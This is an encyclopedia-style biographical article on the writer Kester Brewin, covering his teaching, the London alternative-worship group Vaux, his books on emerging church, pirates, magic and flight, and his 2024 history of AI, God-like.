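# Kester Brewin: London teacher, writer on religion and technology, and author of God-like

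## Brewin's career in schools, an experimental church and a research institute

Kester Brewin is a British writer and former mathematics teacher who works on communications and training at the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research charity that studies how AI and automation affect jobs. Readers interested in AI will most likely know him for *God-like* (2024), his history of AI told through myths and machines, or for the short statement he has proposed for writers to declare how they used AI in a text. He came to the subject from teaching and religion rather than computing. He taught in London schools for more than two decades, and from 1998 he helped run Vaux, a London group that made experimental Christian worship, and his first books were about the church.

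### Teaching and journalism

Brewin comes from a Yorkshire vicarage and taught mathematics in south-east London for "over twenty years", according to his author biography at Everand, an e-book service. Another version of his biography gives the figure as 25 years, which need not conflict. The Everand biography mentions a prize from 2022, so it dates from that year or later, and by April 2024 the article list on his page at Tes, a British magazine for teachers, described him as a former teacher. Either figure probably means he started teaching close to the first years of Vaux.

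Brewin did not always teach full time. The biography on John Murray Press' *Kester Brewin* page, which dates from some time after his first book came out in 2004, describes him as a part-time secondary school teacher, a consultant for BBC Education, a published poet and a regular contributor to the Christian magazine *Third Way*. Day1's *Kester Brewin*, a profile from an American Christian broadcaster, lists much the same roles. Neither includes dates for the BBC work or details of what it involved.

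Brewin worked for a wider range of outlets in the 2010s. He spoke about pirates at TEDx Exeter in 2013 and, according to Everand's *Kester F Brewin*, also wrote and presented for BBC Radio 4, contributed to the anti-consumerist magazine *Adbusters* and wrote regularly about technology for the *Huffington Post*. His articles for Tes were mostly about everyday school matters. In July 2021 he argued there that teachers, not neuroscience, are the key to better learning. In 2022 he wrote about virtual school tours and about schools abroad that had taken in Ukrainian pupils, and in February 2023 about a group of schools still operating in Kyiv and Dnipro. Among his Tes articles since mid-2021, AI first appears in a March 2023 piece on Microsoft's Copilot, published a few months after ChatGPT's release.

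Brewin has also written fiction. An excerpt from his first novel, *Middle Class*, was shortlisted for the Bridport Prize, a British writing competition. Everand dates this to 2020, but *Kester Brewin*, a speaker's biography from the Christian arts festival Greenbelt, dates it to 2022. Everand lists a different shortlisting for 2022, that of his story *The Rot* for the Dinesh Prize for Short Fiction, so someone may have confused the two, though this is a guess.

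### Alternative worship and the emerging church

Vaux belonged to a British movement that its members called alternative worship. It began in the late 1980s among Christians who thought the usual forms of church were badly out of step with the culture around them. In *A definition of alternative worship*, Collins (2002) used discussions inside the movement to compile a collective self-description. The groups wanted to rethink services, leadership and buildings completely, rather than make Christianity look fashionable or steer people into existing congregations. They borrowed freely from both old church traditions and club culture. An organiser worked rather like an exhibition curator, gathering a team that agreed on a theme. Each member made a piece, and the team combined the pieces on the day, generally without rehearsal. Rooms had no stage or front to face.

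The Nine O'Clock Service, which started in the mid-1980s at St Thomas's, an Anglican church in Sheffield, was a model for Britain's alternative worship groups and later a warning to them. In *'Alternative' Worship*, a sociological study of the movement, Guest describes services with dance music and projected images that felt closer to a nightclub than to church. Hundreds of young people travelled across the country to see them. Some moved to Sheffield to join, and others went home and started something smaller. In a half-joking talk to a London gathering in May 1998, quoted in a booklet from the Anglican mission organisation Church Army (2021), Andy Thornton recalled a group that had grown from twelve people to five or six hundred and was "somewhat secretive as to how it achieved all its ends". The Nine O'Clock Service collapsed in 1995. Collins attributes the collapse to abusive leadership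 and recalls a period of suspicion and difficulty for the other British groups.

One response was a study day at Lambeth Palace, the Archbishop of Canterbury's London residence. According to Guest, it was partly meant to show the church hierarchy that the trouble in Sheffield had come from the way the group handled authority, not from its style of worship. Guest found that the surviving groups were wary of strong leaders, shared out the leading roles in a service and left little or no room for preaching. A small planning team usually designed each service afresh, once or twice a month, in a host church that was most often Anglican. Between 20 and 50 people came. Most were middle class and had been to university, and most long-standing members had a background in evangelicalism, the branch of Protestantism that stresses the Bible and personal conversion. Guest formed these impressions from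 interviews, websites, visits and about three months inside one group in the north of England. Brewin broadly fits the description. *I might be wrong* (2019), a journal article on his ideas about the church, describes him as a fervent evangelical in early adulthood.

From about 2000 a second name, "emerging church", came into general use. Hunt (2010), in *'Inhabiting a space on the outer edges of religious life'*, defines it as an innovating and somewhat controversial Christian movement that tries to be spiritually relevant in contemporary culture to people inside and outside its loose boundaries. The word "emerging" alluded to the science of emergence, which deals with systems that organise themselves without anyone in charge. Brewin took the allusion seriously, and his first book, *The Complex Christ*, was published in the United States as *Signs of Emergence*. The two labels continued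 to overlap. Rienstra visited London groups in early 2004 and reports in *Learning from Creative Tension* that "emerging" was more common in North America, while "alternative" was preferred in Britain. Collins adds that some people took "emerging church" to mean only one evangelical tendency, and went back to "alternative worship" to signal a more liturgical background. By then the Church of England had begun to encourage such experiments through an initiative called Fresh Expressions.

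### Vaux

Vaux met at St Peter's Church on Kennington Lane in south London. *Vaux*, a page on Small Fire, where Steve Collins publishes his photographs of alternative worship, traces the group to core members of the nightclub organisation Abundant. Vaux held a second-birthday service in November 2000, so it must have started in late 1998.

Brewin was probably one of several founders of Vaux, given how these groups worked. Nomad Podcast, a British programme about faith and doubt, introduces him as the "founder of" Vaux, but its notes to *Pirates and the Death of the Emerging Church* (2010) call him one of the founding members, and *I might be wrong* describes him as one of the group's principal instigators. His role in individual services is much harder to establish. Collins's captions credit Nic Hughes with the projections for one service and Tim Bayes with the concrete-casting at another.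 They do not assign Brewin a task at any of the services described below, and he appears in them only as an author, quoted at the closing meal.

The record of such events is thin and comes largely from Collins, a sympathetic participant. He remarks that his photographs are now the only public record of many of them. In Small Fire's *Some personal notes*, he says he took the photographs partly so that other groups could copy the ideas. The photographs can also mislead, as Vaux looks red in many of them because the film picked up infra-red radiation from the church's heaters, which nobody in the room could see.

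In 2001 Vaux set out to write liturgies for city people, because so much church language takes its images from the countryside. At the February service, which Small Fire's *Concrete liturgy* documents, a map of London covered part of the floor, and members of the congregation used fluorescent paint to draw a journey they had made that week. When the lights went out, the map glowed white and the trails yellow, and the liturgy named the trails as some of the places where Christ had been. During Communion, the shared bread and wine of Christian worship, people went into a side chapel and recorded secret prayers on a cassette. At the end of the service, the cassette was cast into a slab of concrete, where it remained visible but could never be played. Vaux took a version of the service to the Greenbelt festival the same year, using a map of Britain. According to Small Fire's *Urban mass*, the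 crowd there was so large that the dancers could hardly find room.

Other services were quieter. Small Fire's *Chill* describes one in July 1999 that had no speech. A member of the group painted four images, each accompanied by a text and a piece of ambient music. According to Small Fire, people at a service in June 2002 prayed inside circles of candles, first alone, then with two or three others, then all together facing outwards. They then took Communion four at a time from a table that a motor turned slowly.

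Vaux's most controversial service took place in January 2002 and shared its title with Small Fire's *God is found in the shit*. Its theme was that God enters human dirt to redeem it rather than staying pure. People wrote down the dirt in their own lives on toilet paper. Someone had broken the bread by throwing it on the floor and had spilt the wine across the altar. The congregation came up in pairs, with a mirror on each side, and watched themselves eat and drink. Collins admitted that his published account of the evening exposed Vaux to controversy, mainly over disrespect to the bread and wine.

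Rienstra had a different worry about the London groups, which he does not name. Many of the services he attended used bread and wine without any of the traditional words, and worshippers ate and drank by themselves. One organiser told him that the group could not agree on what to say. Rienstra called the result "sacramentish". His criticism applies only partly to Vaux, where taking Communion while watching oneself in a mirror was rather solitary. Small Fire's *Urban mass* describes a more communal service in November 2004, with a written liturgy, at which each person received the bread and wine and then waited to give them to the next. The congregation had taken off their shoes that evening as a sign that they meant to stay, and all ended up throwing them down around the altar. The new vicar also reprimanded the group for its treatment of the altar.

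Vaux held its last service in June 2005, which Small Fire describes part by part. The congregation waited outside a ring of screens until they had asked one another's permission to enter. A section titled "Mistakes we knew we were making" replayed videos on the group's old themes, including dirt, justice and the city as a spiritual place. The congregation then watched a film of a railway platform and waited in silence with the commuters for ten minutes until a train came. At Communion, a person stood at each corner of the altar with bread and wine, and each person who received them took the server's place and served the next. The altar had a map of central London on it, with the church at the centre. The service ended with a burst of images set to the Beatles' "A Day in the Life", followed by silent photographs of the streets outside.

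A farewell meal of lamb, bitter herbs and red wine followed in July. The only recorded reason for stopping is a passage from *The Complex Christ*, reproduced in Small Fire's *End 2*. In it, Brewin argues that people who never stop what they are doing cannot notice anything new, and that fear of losing momentum or looking like failures keeps churches going past their time: "Our structures must serve us, not us serve them." He had published this a year before Vaux closed, so he did not invent the argument afterwards to justify the closure, and he was still arguing for temporary churches on the Nomad podcast in 2010. Collins does not record whether tiredness or the friction with the vicar also played a part.

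*I might be wrong* gives different dates, 1998 to 2008, for Brewin's time as an instigator of Vaux. Dated photographs of a last service and a last meal are better evidence that Vaux ended in 2005, though the longer span may include later activity under the same name. The name continued in Vaux Books, also listed as Vaux Publishing, the imprint that later published *God-like*. Everand's longer biography describes Brewin's move from the orthodox faith of his childhood to a "Christian atheism".

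### The Institute for the Future of Work

Brewin now works for the Institute for the Future of Work. Its *The team* page lists two co-founders, Christopher Pissarides and Naomi Climer. Pissarides, an economist at the London School of Economics, won the 2010 Nobel Prize in Economics for work on labour markets. Climer is an engineer and was the first woman to lead the Institution of Engineering and Technology. The founding director, Anna Thomas, used to be a barrister specialising in employment law and was head of policy for the Future of Work Commission.

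IFOW's staff study how AI affects workplaces, what makes a job good or bad for the worker, and how young people can get into decent work. Most of its many outside fellows are academics, in fields from labour economics to data protection. The institute also has community researchers in Grimsby, a port town in the east of England, one of whom spent years working in warehouses and factories.

It is unclear when Brewin joined IFOW. If he came straight from teaching, the biographies place the move between 2022 and early 2024. He may have worked elsewhere first, because IFOW also credits him with experience of advocacy and communications in the education and trade union sectors, and the other biographies do not mention the union work. Older notes, including Greenbelt's, list him as Head of Communications. As of September 2026, his title was Associate Director of Communications and Training Development.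 Other people direct the institute's research, so Brewin writes about AI and jobs as a communicator who works alongside labour-market researchers.

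## The earlier books: church, pirates, magic and flight

Over five books between 2004 and 2016, Brewin went from proposing how churches could change to arguing that people would live better without a supernatural God. He wrote the first two mainly for Christians and the other three, on pirates, magicians and flight, for a wider readership, though all five discuss religion.

### The Complex Christ: churches without a planner

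SPCK, a Christian publisher in London, published *The Complex Christ* in August 2004. Brewin was teaching at a large inner-London comprehensive and had just finished a paper on government policy and school reform for the think tank Demos, so he was thinking about how to change schools and churches at about the same time. In July 2007 Baker Books published the American edition, *Signs of Emergence*, in a series linked to Emergent Village, an emerging-church network.

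The book is about how a church can change. To explain the decline of churches, Brewin looks at what they do collectively. Some Christians blame a lack of personal holiness, which he calls "a dangerous and wrong position". He compares churches to the American railways. If the railways' builders had really cared about transporting people, he writes, they would now own the airlines. He argues that churches make the same mistake when they put their effort into reviving an old form of service.

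Brewin then works through the Christian story in order. Dirksen (2010) summarises the early steps in *Signs Of Emergence*. Real change begins with grief for what has gone, because grieving brings back memories that hint at what could come next. A church then has to wait, as Christians do in Advent, the season before Christmas. The next step is the incarnation, the belief that God became human in Jesus. Brewin stresses that God arrived by being born, and says that churches should likewise re-emerge into their communities "as infants", in need of the people around them. He disapproves of churches that borrow from popular culture to look cool.

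These ideas draw on the theory of emergence, or self-organisation, to which the movement's name alludes. Ants that follow one another's scent trails, for example, can find a short route to food although no ant knows the terrain. Brewin thinks churches can organise themselves similarly. A review in Christianity Today quotes his view that self-organising systems "don't need top-down hierarchies to evolve". An emergent church, as he describes it, is open to its surroundings and learns from them. Its members share knowledge, and its leaders serve rather than command. It should live "on the edge of chaos", a phrase from complexity theory for the zone between rigid order and disorder. He also wants churches to reach what the psychologist James Fowler called conjunctive faith, a stage at which people accept that truth can be expressed in more than one way. Nobody can say in advance what such a church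 will look like, because it will evolve differently in each place.

The later chapters apply the idea to cities, gifts and dirt. A church built around gifts would stop treating worshippers as consumers who expect to get something out of the service. A church that accepted dirt would stop enforcing the line between clean and unclean, which was also the theme of Vaux's most controversial service. Dirksen liked the ideas about cities and gifts but struggled with those about dirt.

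In the chapter on cities, Brewin notes that the Bible opens in a garden and closes in a city, the New Jerusalem. He infers that God's attitude must have evolved, so that "God somehow becomes city-positive", and concludes that Christians should make their homes in cities and look for God among the graffiti. Ariel, who wrote BitterSweetLife's review *Signs of Emergence* (2007), thought this came close to process theology, in which God is not fully in control and develops along with the world. When a reader objected that the Bible does describe a move from garden to city, Ariel answered that the sequence has no bearing on whether God changed. Ariel's reasoning is sound, because a story can end in a new place without its author having changed their mind.

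The New Testament scholar Scot McKnight had a more practical complaint. In his Patheos review, *Analogies to "church"*, he thought the book explained better than any other why the word "emergent" mattered to the movement, but he kept saying to himself, "Give me something concrete, brother." Brewin replied in the comments under Ariel's review that an emergent system is grown locally, so "there is no model to buy into", and that readers given examples tend to copy them and miss the principle. He added that he had deliberately not tried to convince people intellectually, because he thought this could lead them away from action.

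The reply is consistent, but it makes the theory very hard to test. If no example may count as a model, it is unclear what a failed emergent church would look like. McKnight had also suggested the first Christian communities as an example, which Brewin could have used without offering a blueprint. In Paul's letters, these communities appear to have had little hierarchy and to have relied on their members' varied gifts.

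The analogy with nature describes the spread of alternative worship fairly well, since people visited a group, went home and tried their own version without anyone directing them. It is weaker as a guide to what a church should do. Unlike ants in a colony, church members often argue about what their community is for, and some of them control the building. Removing formal hierarchy does not remove power either, as the British groups had learned from the Nine O'Clock Service. The largest gap is probably the one that worried Ariel. Evolution favours whatever survives, and a church could survive by dropping everything it was founded to teach. Brewin needs a standard from outside the theory of emergence to tell a good adaptation from a bad one.

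The British writer Moynagh reached similar conclusions in a way that avoids some of these problems. According to MODEM (2016), a network concerned with church leadership and management, he drew on research by Ralph Stacey and Patricia Shaw that treats organisations as conversations. A conversation is still unpredictable, but the people in it have intentions and can disagree, so it seems a better model of a congregation than an ant colony.

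### Other: a God who loses

Hodder Faith published *Other* in 2010. Brewin starts from the commandment to love God and to love one's neighbour as oneself, and asks what kind of selves people must be to live in harmony with others. He finds something strange, or "other", in oneself, in God and in the neighbour. He thinks failure to engage with this strangeness underlies many troubles, from noisy neighbours to international terrorism.

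In a passage on the crucifixion, reproduced in Goodreads' *Other Quotes*, Brewin writes that God almost deliberately loses on the cross, as if duped by a frightened group of clerics, and so refuses to play power games at all. He sincerely believes that a church adopting strategies for "winning" people will therefore end up in power politics, supporting wars and losing its concern for others. His reading of the cross is striking, but he offers no evidence for the prediction, and plenty of churches plan for growth without backing a war.

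Brewin was already thinking about pirates. Greenbelt suggested in notes for a talk connected with the book that pirates, with their "short and merry lives", might hold clues to living with the other.

### Mutiny!: what pirates say about property

*Mutiny!*, published in June 2012, opens with Brewin's son, who kept getting invited to pirate parties but never to an aggravated-robbery party. The book asks why people enjoy this one kind of thief so much. Vaux published a second edition in 2016.

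Brewin's answer is about ownership. In the early 1700s the European powers were enclosing land and sea, reserving for a few people resources that many had used. They needed ships and sailors to do it, and the sailors' masters treated them brutally. In a 2013 talk on the book, summarised in TEDxExeter's *Countering political turmoil with a real summer of love* (2017), Brewin said that a ship's log marked a sailor's death with a skull and crossbones. Sailors who turned pirate lived better and more equally. They stole, but so did the empires, and in Brewin's view the authorities hated pirates mainly for refusing to hand the loot to the king.

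Brewin draws a general rule from this history. In a passage of the talk that Bollier transcribed in *The Rarely Told Story*, he proposes that "whenever we see pirates, we see a system in some kind of trouble". He sees piracy as a sign that something belonging to ordinary people has been taken away. His modern example is Radio Caroline, a pirate station that played pop music when the BBC had a monopoly on radio. He says the BBC broadcast only an hour of pop a week. In the book he adds Somali fishermen who lost their catch to European trawlers and toxic waste, and stretches the idea to the Arab Spring and Luke Skywalker.

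Andrew Perriman, a theologian who reviewed the book in *Kester Brewin on the failed "mutiny" of the prodigal son* (2015), thought that it stretched the definition of piracy but that "the fabric just about holds together". That may be generous, because Brewin's rule does not help to tell whether a street seller of copied DVDs is resisting the film studios' control of culture or just needs the money.

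Some historians would recognise Brewin's eighteenth-century pirates. Marcus Rediker, whose 2004 history of the period is the basis for the graphic novel *Under the Banner of King Death*, also writes about abused sailors who mutinied and then ran their ships with elected officers and equal shares of plunder. Publishers Weekly, though, calls the graphic novel "didactic" and a fable of political liberation. Gabriel Kuhn is more cautious. Although he is something of a radical himself, he looks for honest middle ground between conservative and radical accounts, according to Holme's (2020) review of his book *Life Under the Jolly Roger*. In LCIL's *Pirates in the Legal Imagination*, the legal scholar Tor Krever describes the pirate of stage and screen as both heroic and violent.

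Brewin's account of conditions at sea and the relative equality of some crews is fairly well supported, but his portrayal of pirates as principled reformers is less so. Perriman lists abolitionism among the virtues Brewin attributes to them, yet some pirate crews sold the enslaved Africans they captured. Brewin admits that pirates did terrible things, but he says they did them "on behalf of the collective unconscious", which explains very little about any particular crew.

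The book ends with religion, reinterpreting a parable from Luke's Gospel. In the parable, a younger son takes his inheritance early, wastes it abroad and ends up feeding pigs during a famine. He goes home hoping to be hired as a servant, and his father welcomes him with a feast. Christians usually read this as a story of forgiveness, but Brewin reads it as a failed mutiny. In his version, the son is an idealist who dislikes how his father does business and wants to share the family's wealth more fairly, and feeding pigs is honest work. When famine comes, the son does not want to burden others, so he settles for going home as a servant and telling his father about the people dying of hunger nearby. The father, who has been dreading talk of redistribution, heads off the plan with kindness, and the son is too tired to resist. At the feast, the father celebrates a son who was dead and has come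 back to life, but the son thinks he was alive and is now dead again.

Brewin then applies the story twice more. He casts the church as the son who set out to do something radical but retreated to comfort, and Jesus as the son who went through with it and broke with his father's "blocked" religion.

Perriman objected that Luke sets the parable after religious leaders have complained that Jesus eats with sinners. The story is about whether it is right to celebrate when such people return. Brewin's version drops that question, and his phrase "Whether Luke meant it or not" suggests that he knew it. Surprisingly, this did not trouble Perriman, who thought that readers who are clear about the literal meaning are freer to misread a text for effect. He even judged this misreading more "right" than the traditional one. Brewin's reading does make a reader wonder where the father's money came from.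 But it also repeats an old Christian habit of treating Judaism as the dead religion that Jesus had to escape, which is odd given Brewin's sympathy for outcasts.

### After Magic and radical theology

Brewin wrote about the son fighting his father's power in *Mutiny!*, then about people who give up their own extraordinary power in *After Magic* (2013), an e-book sold through the self-publishing service Lulu. He argues that in stories about magic, superheroes and contact with the beyond, a hero's real humanity appears only when he renounces his "potent arts".

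The phrase comes from *The Tempest*, which is also the clearest example. Shakespeare's Prospero, the exiled Duke of Milan, has learned magic on an island. He raises a storm that brings his enemies ashore and soon has them at his mercy, but he forgives them and promises to break his staff and drown his book. He ends the play by telling the audience that the only strength he has left is his own. In Brewin's reading, Prospero becomes fully human when he has to deal with other people without magic. According to Everand, Brewin's work places Harry Potter and Batman alongside Prospero.

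Prospero gives up magic only after using it to win back his dukedom and arrange a royal marriage for his daughter. Someone still stuck on the island might see less to admire in giving it up. The play supports Brewin's claim that power over others gets in the way of forgiving them, but it does not show that Prospero could have managed without that power.

Brewin's real target is belief in God. He describes "super-nature" as making an infinite demand on people, and asks what life would be like beyond it. This is radical theology, which keeps Christian stories and practices while giving up, or suspending, belief in a supernatural God who intervenes. In *Radical Theology and Emerging Christianity*, Moody (2016) traces radical theology's philosophical roots to Hegel and Nietzsche, and uses Brewin and the Northern Irish writer Peter Rollins as her two cases of how it has reached religious practice.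 The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek, whom Brewin cites in *Mutiny!*, is one of the main thinkers behind it. For Žižek, the death of God on the cross means that there is no "big Other", no authority that guarantees the social order makes sense, so people have to take responsibility themselves. Pastor Dawn's *Prodigal Pirate Tragedy?* describes Brewin's version in much the same terms.

Brewin's books show how he came to break with orthodox belief. In *The Complex Christ*, God is still real but learns and changes. In *Other*, God loses on purpose. In *Mutiny!*, a son must defy his father, and by *After Magic*, the supernatural is something to give up. Each book takes away a little more of God's power, so the break looks less sudden than it would to someone who read only the first and the fourth.

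Brewin said on the Nomad Podcast that he wanted people to notice the gods they already have, not to help them stop believing in God. By gods he meant systems and structures that demand so much that they diminish people's humanity. "Once we have killed those gods, we can then better love one another," he said. Even a person who has never been to church could have a god in this sense, such as a career.

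He also took these ideas to the Greenbelt festival in August 2013, where he developed a series of sessions on radical theology with Rollins, Marika Rose and the American philosopher John Caputo. joninbetween's *Greenbelt 2013* (2013), an attendee's blog report, lists absence, the death of God and kenosis, or self-emptying, as the key concepts. Caputo argued that an impossible demand always unsettles whatever people have built, and used Rosa Parks to show how such a demand can lead to action in the present. The blogger concluded that churches should start many projects knowing that all of them are temporary, a view Brewin had reached by a different route nine years earlier.

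Two objections seem serious. The first is that if the aim is for people to love one another better, it is not obvious why they need the crucifixion. Žižek answers that a true materialist has to go through the Christian experience of God's death, but this will hardly persuade a humanist who has managed without it. The second comes from Rowan Williams, a former Archbishop of Canterbury, who has questioned whether God's silence proves anything. He was reviewing a novel by Philip Pullman, whose ideas joninbetween considers close to radical theology. Pullman's Jesus gives up on God because no answer comes. Williams replied that in the Gospels Jesus gets no answer either, and takes it on himself to be the answer. He added that Christians have long challenged their own easy images of God without concluding that there is no God.

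### Getting High: machines, drugs and heaven

*Getting High*, published by Vaux in April 2016, is the most personal of the five books. Brewin asks, "Why have we never been content to keep our feet on the ground?" He looks for the answer in the history of flight and in his own life, which he says was blighted by the desire for transcendence after a family tragedy.

The history runs from shamanic ritual and Renaissance artists through the Montgolfier brothers, who built the first hot-air balloon to carry people, to the 1960s, when NASA sent astronauts to the Moon and the counterculture took LSD. Brewin treats both as expressions of a single desire to get high, and religion as an older form of it. He knew the religious form from his evangelical years, when, according to *I might be wrong*, he was "getting high on evangelical ecstasy". The same article interprets the book as an account of how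 technology came to stand in for the old longing for something ultimate. According to the Nomad Podcast's notes, Brewin came to see Christianity as one more way he had tried to escape childhood pain.

Brewin applied the argument to digital technology in a 2017 talk at TEDxExeter. "LCD is the new LSD," he said, meaning the screens of phones and computers. He said people gaze at icons in the hope of visions, almost worship their devices and, like drug users, end up dropping out. He compared the present to the Summer of Love of 1967, when political anxiety had also made people want to escape. He called for a new counterculture that would stay on the ground and work for peace and equality. In *God-like*, he returned to people's devotion to machines.

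The link between rockets, drugs and prayer depends a good deal on the word "high". An LSD trip and a Moon landing both take people away from ordinary life, but the Moon landing also took years of engineering and a government in a race with the Soviet Union, and few of the engineers were dropping out of society. The comparison works better for the people who watched. Someone watching a rocket or looking at a phone may well be hoping for what Brewin once hoped for in church. His own history is evidence for that narrower point, though only from one case.

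## God-like: a history of AI told through myths and machines

*God-like* came out on 15 March 2024, eight years after *Getting High*. In it, Brewin again looks for an old desire behind a modern machine. He argues that although AI is a new technology, people have wanted something like it for centuries, and their old stories about this wish can help them live with the result. The subtitle calls the book "a 500-year history of Artificial Intelligence in myths, machines, monsters". Nick Hilton interviewed Brewin shortly before publication, and the notes to Hilton's *A Brief History of (predominantly Artificial) Intelligence* recommend treating the book as a history of the impulse that led to AI, rather than of AI itself. That is probably the better description, since two of the three episodes the publisher uses to promote the book concern machines that were not built to think.

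### Publication

The 2024 paperback of Brewin's *God-like* has 214 pages and lists Vaux Publishing as its publisher. The 2025 audiobook, read by Brewin, runs a little over six hours and lists Vaux Books.

Vaux Books is probably Brewin's own imprint. Its other known titles, *After Magic* (2013), *Getting High* (2016) and the second edition of *Mutiny!* (2016), are also his. The ISBNs also suggest this. Publishers buy them in blocks, and *God-like* shares a block of only ten with the second edition of *Mutiny!*, so the business must be very small. Brewin is its clearest connection with the Vaux collective, and other former members may not be involved in the imprint.

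Several historical claims in the publisher's description of *God-like* are wrong or misleading. The description is an advertisement, and the book may be more accurate. If Brewin does run the imprint, though, he presumably approved the description and may have written it.

### The friar, the engineer and the ex-soldier

The description opens with three scenes and gives no names. In the first, a monk dies at the stake in 1600 for claiming to have built a device that would let him know all things. This is almost certainly Giordano Bruno, an Italian philosopher and former Dominican friar whom the authorities in Rome burned that February. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Giordano Bruno*, he wandered Europe for twenty years, taught the art of memory to kings and scholars, and designed memory systems with rotating wheels. The classical method was to imagine a building and leave a fixed image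 in each room, while Bruno's wheels could produce new combinations. In one design, each wheel had 150 positions, so even two wheels gave 22,500 pairs.

Bruno did design such devices, but he was not executed for them. Much of the trial record is lost, and historians rely heavily on a summary that came to light in the 1940s. The accusations in it concern the Trinity, the divinity of Christ, the bread and wine of the Mass, the virginity of Mary, the movement of souls from one body to another and the existence of many worlds. Witnesses also accused him of magic and divination, the closest the record comes to Brewin's all-knowing device. Historians disagree about how much his belief in many worlds counted against him. Bruno had published a book about the wheels in Paris in 1582 and dedicated it to the French king, Henri III, who gave him a paid lectureship.

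The art of memory played an indirect part in Bruno's arrest. Giovanni Mocenigo, a Venetian nobleman, invited Bruno to his house to teach him the art, felt cheated by the lessons and denounced him to the Inquisition in 1592. This story would also have made a good opening, and a more accurate one. The publisher's version suggests that the Church foresaw a thinking machine and tried to stop it, but Bruno's life doesn't show that anyone feared a mechanical aid to knowing everything enough to kill over it. It does show that someone in the sixteenth century wanted such an aid, which is enough to support Brewin's argument about old desires.

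In the second scene, America's leading scientist watches Trinity, the first test of the atomic bomb, and then outlines a memory machine that will help end war. The details fit Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American scientific research during the Second World War. In *As We May Think*, an essay in *The Atlantic*, he imagined a desk called the memex that would store its owner's books, letters and records on microfilm and show them on screens. The owner could link any of these items into a trail that another person could follow later.

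The publisher's order of events is not quite right, because Bush wrote about the machine before he saw the explosion. *The Atlantic* published the essay in its July 1945 issue, and the test took place on 16 July. He had been developing the idea since the 1930s. The publisher's order may come from the shorter version that *Life* magazine ran in September, after the bombing of Hiroshima. Bush hoped that people who could consult the whole human record might grow wiser before they destroyed themselves, but he admitted that they might not manage it in time, and he did not promise that the memex would end war.

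The ex-soldier in the third scene is Douglas Engelbart, who had in fact been a radar technician in the US Navy. He read about Bush's machine while stationed in the Philippines at the end of the war. In December 1968, at a computer conference in San Francisco, he spent an hour and a half demonstrating a system for "augmenting human intellect". He moved a pointer with a mouse, jumped between linked documents and edited a text with a colleague some 30 miles away, whose face appeared on the screen. In the description, he is "Zeus-like, dealing lightning with both hands". The phrase about lightning is usually credited to Charles Thacker, a computer engineer.

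Bush influenced Engelbart, whose work in turn influenced the personal computer and the web. Engelbart's link to ChatGPT is less direct. He wanted to make people more capable, while AI researchers wanted machines to do the thinking, and in the 1960s these were more or less rival programmes. Generative AI owes more to work on artificial neurons, which began in 1943 with a mathematical model by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. Brewin may well cover this work. Tad DeLay, who writes on religion and psychoanalysis, reviewed the book on Goodreads and said it gives a clear history of AI and cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, from the 1940s to the present. He mentions "some older precursors" only in brackets.

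Judging by DeLay's summary, the 500 years in the subtitle seem generous. The book's account of the centuries before 1940 seems to rest largely on Bruno and on works of art and literature, including the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, where Michelangelo painted God bringing Adam to life in about 1511. This would be thin for a history of a technology but is more reasonable for a history of a wish, because people can paint or write about a thing long before anyone can build it.

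### Faustus and Frankenstein

The description also mentions Faustus and Frankenstein but doesn't explain how Brewin uses them. Both are familiar from arguments about technology, and they give rather different warnings. The lesson of Christopher Marlowe's play, written about 1590, is that Faustus should never have made his bargain. He sells his soul for 24 years of knowledge and power, wastes much of the time on tricks, and offers to burn his books only when the devils are coming for him.

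Mary Shelley's Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature and runs away from it. The creature teaches itself to speak and read, looks for company, and turns to murder after people repeatedly drive it off. Frankenstein's worst failure comes after the experiment has succeeded, when he will not look after what he has made. This reading fits Brewin's book better than one that treats the novel as another story about forbidden knowledge. AI already exists, so a warning against making it comes rather late, but advice about what makers owe to their creation and to everyone who has to live near it is still useful.

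### Where the title comes from

According to the publisher's description, "the UK government's own lead on AI" hailed the technology as "god-like". This appears to refer to Ian Hogarth, who published the essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI" in the *Financial Times* in April 2023. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-like AI* (2023) introduces him as an investor in AI start-ups and co-author of an annual report on the field. He was not working for the government when he published the essay, but it made him chair of its new AI taskforce two months later.

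"Hailed" is a worse mistake than the job title, because Hogarth was warning about god-like AI. He wrote that it "could be a force beyond our control or understanding", and that it might make the human race obsolete or destroy it. He asked companies to cooperate rather than race, accept some government oversight and spend more on alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. He was also writing about a future system much more capable than the chatbots of 2023, whereas the description applies "god-like" to technology that people are already welcoming "amongst us".

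Hogarth, a technology investor, explains faith in AI by grief and the wish for rescue, much as Brewin had explained his own faith in *Getting High*. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum reproduces part of the ending of Hogarth's essay, in which he describes his younger sister, a doctor, who developed an incurable brain tumour in 2012 and died three years later. The family had hoped desperately for a new treatment. "I understand why people want to believe," he writes, and he calls the optimists "evangelists".

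### Why people want such machines

After three opening scenes about the desire to know more, Brewin turns in the book's conclusion to the desire for ease. In a passage copied out by a Goodreads reviewer, he returns to the creation story in Genesis. God made human beings on the sixth day and rested on the seventh, so their first full day was a day off. "We were born to laziness," Brewin writes, and he sees the history of technology as a history of humanity's attempts to get back to that ease. His examples include dishwashers, electric pepper mills and the first webcam, which computer scientists set up to save themselves a walk to an empty coffee pot. The remote control, he writes, turned watching television into "a long-form sacrament of immobility". The passage ends with Jesus's invitation to the heavy laden to come to him for rest, an invitation that now seems to come from the machine.

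The passage is funny, and it makes a serious point about people asking machines for something they once asked of God. But its account of Genesis is selective. In the second chapter, before anything has gone wrong, God puts Adam in the garden to till it and look after it. Adam's work becomes painful only after he disobeys.

Laziness also doesn't explain Brewin's heroes well. Bruno's wheels took great effort to learn, and Engelbart expected people to train for his system much as they would for a musical instrument. The desire to know everything and the desire to rest can exist together, and Brewin says only that technology is *one* of the ways people have looked for ease. But the two desires lead to different worries about AI. Someone who wants to know everything may trust the machine's answers too much, someone who wants to rest may stop learning how to check them, and a person using ChatGPT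 can do both at once.

### Living alongside AI

Brewin concludes that people will have to learn to live with AI. Descriptions of the book and of his talks differ on how well this is likely to go. The publisher writes of learning to "live alongside" the technology. Tripp Fuller, an American podcaster and a friend of Brewin, asks in his notes for an interview how to "survive alongside" it. The description of Brewin's Greenbelt festival talk, *A 500-year history of AI*, uses much the same wording but has "thrive alongside".

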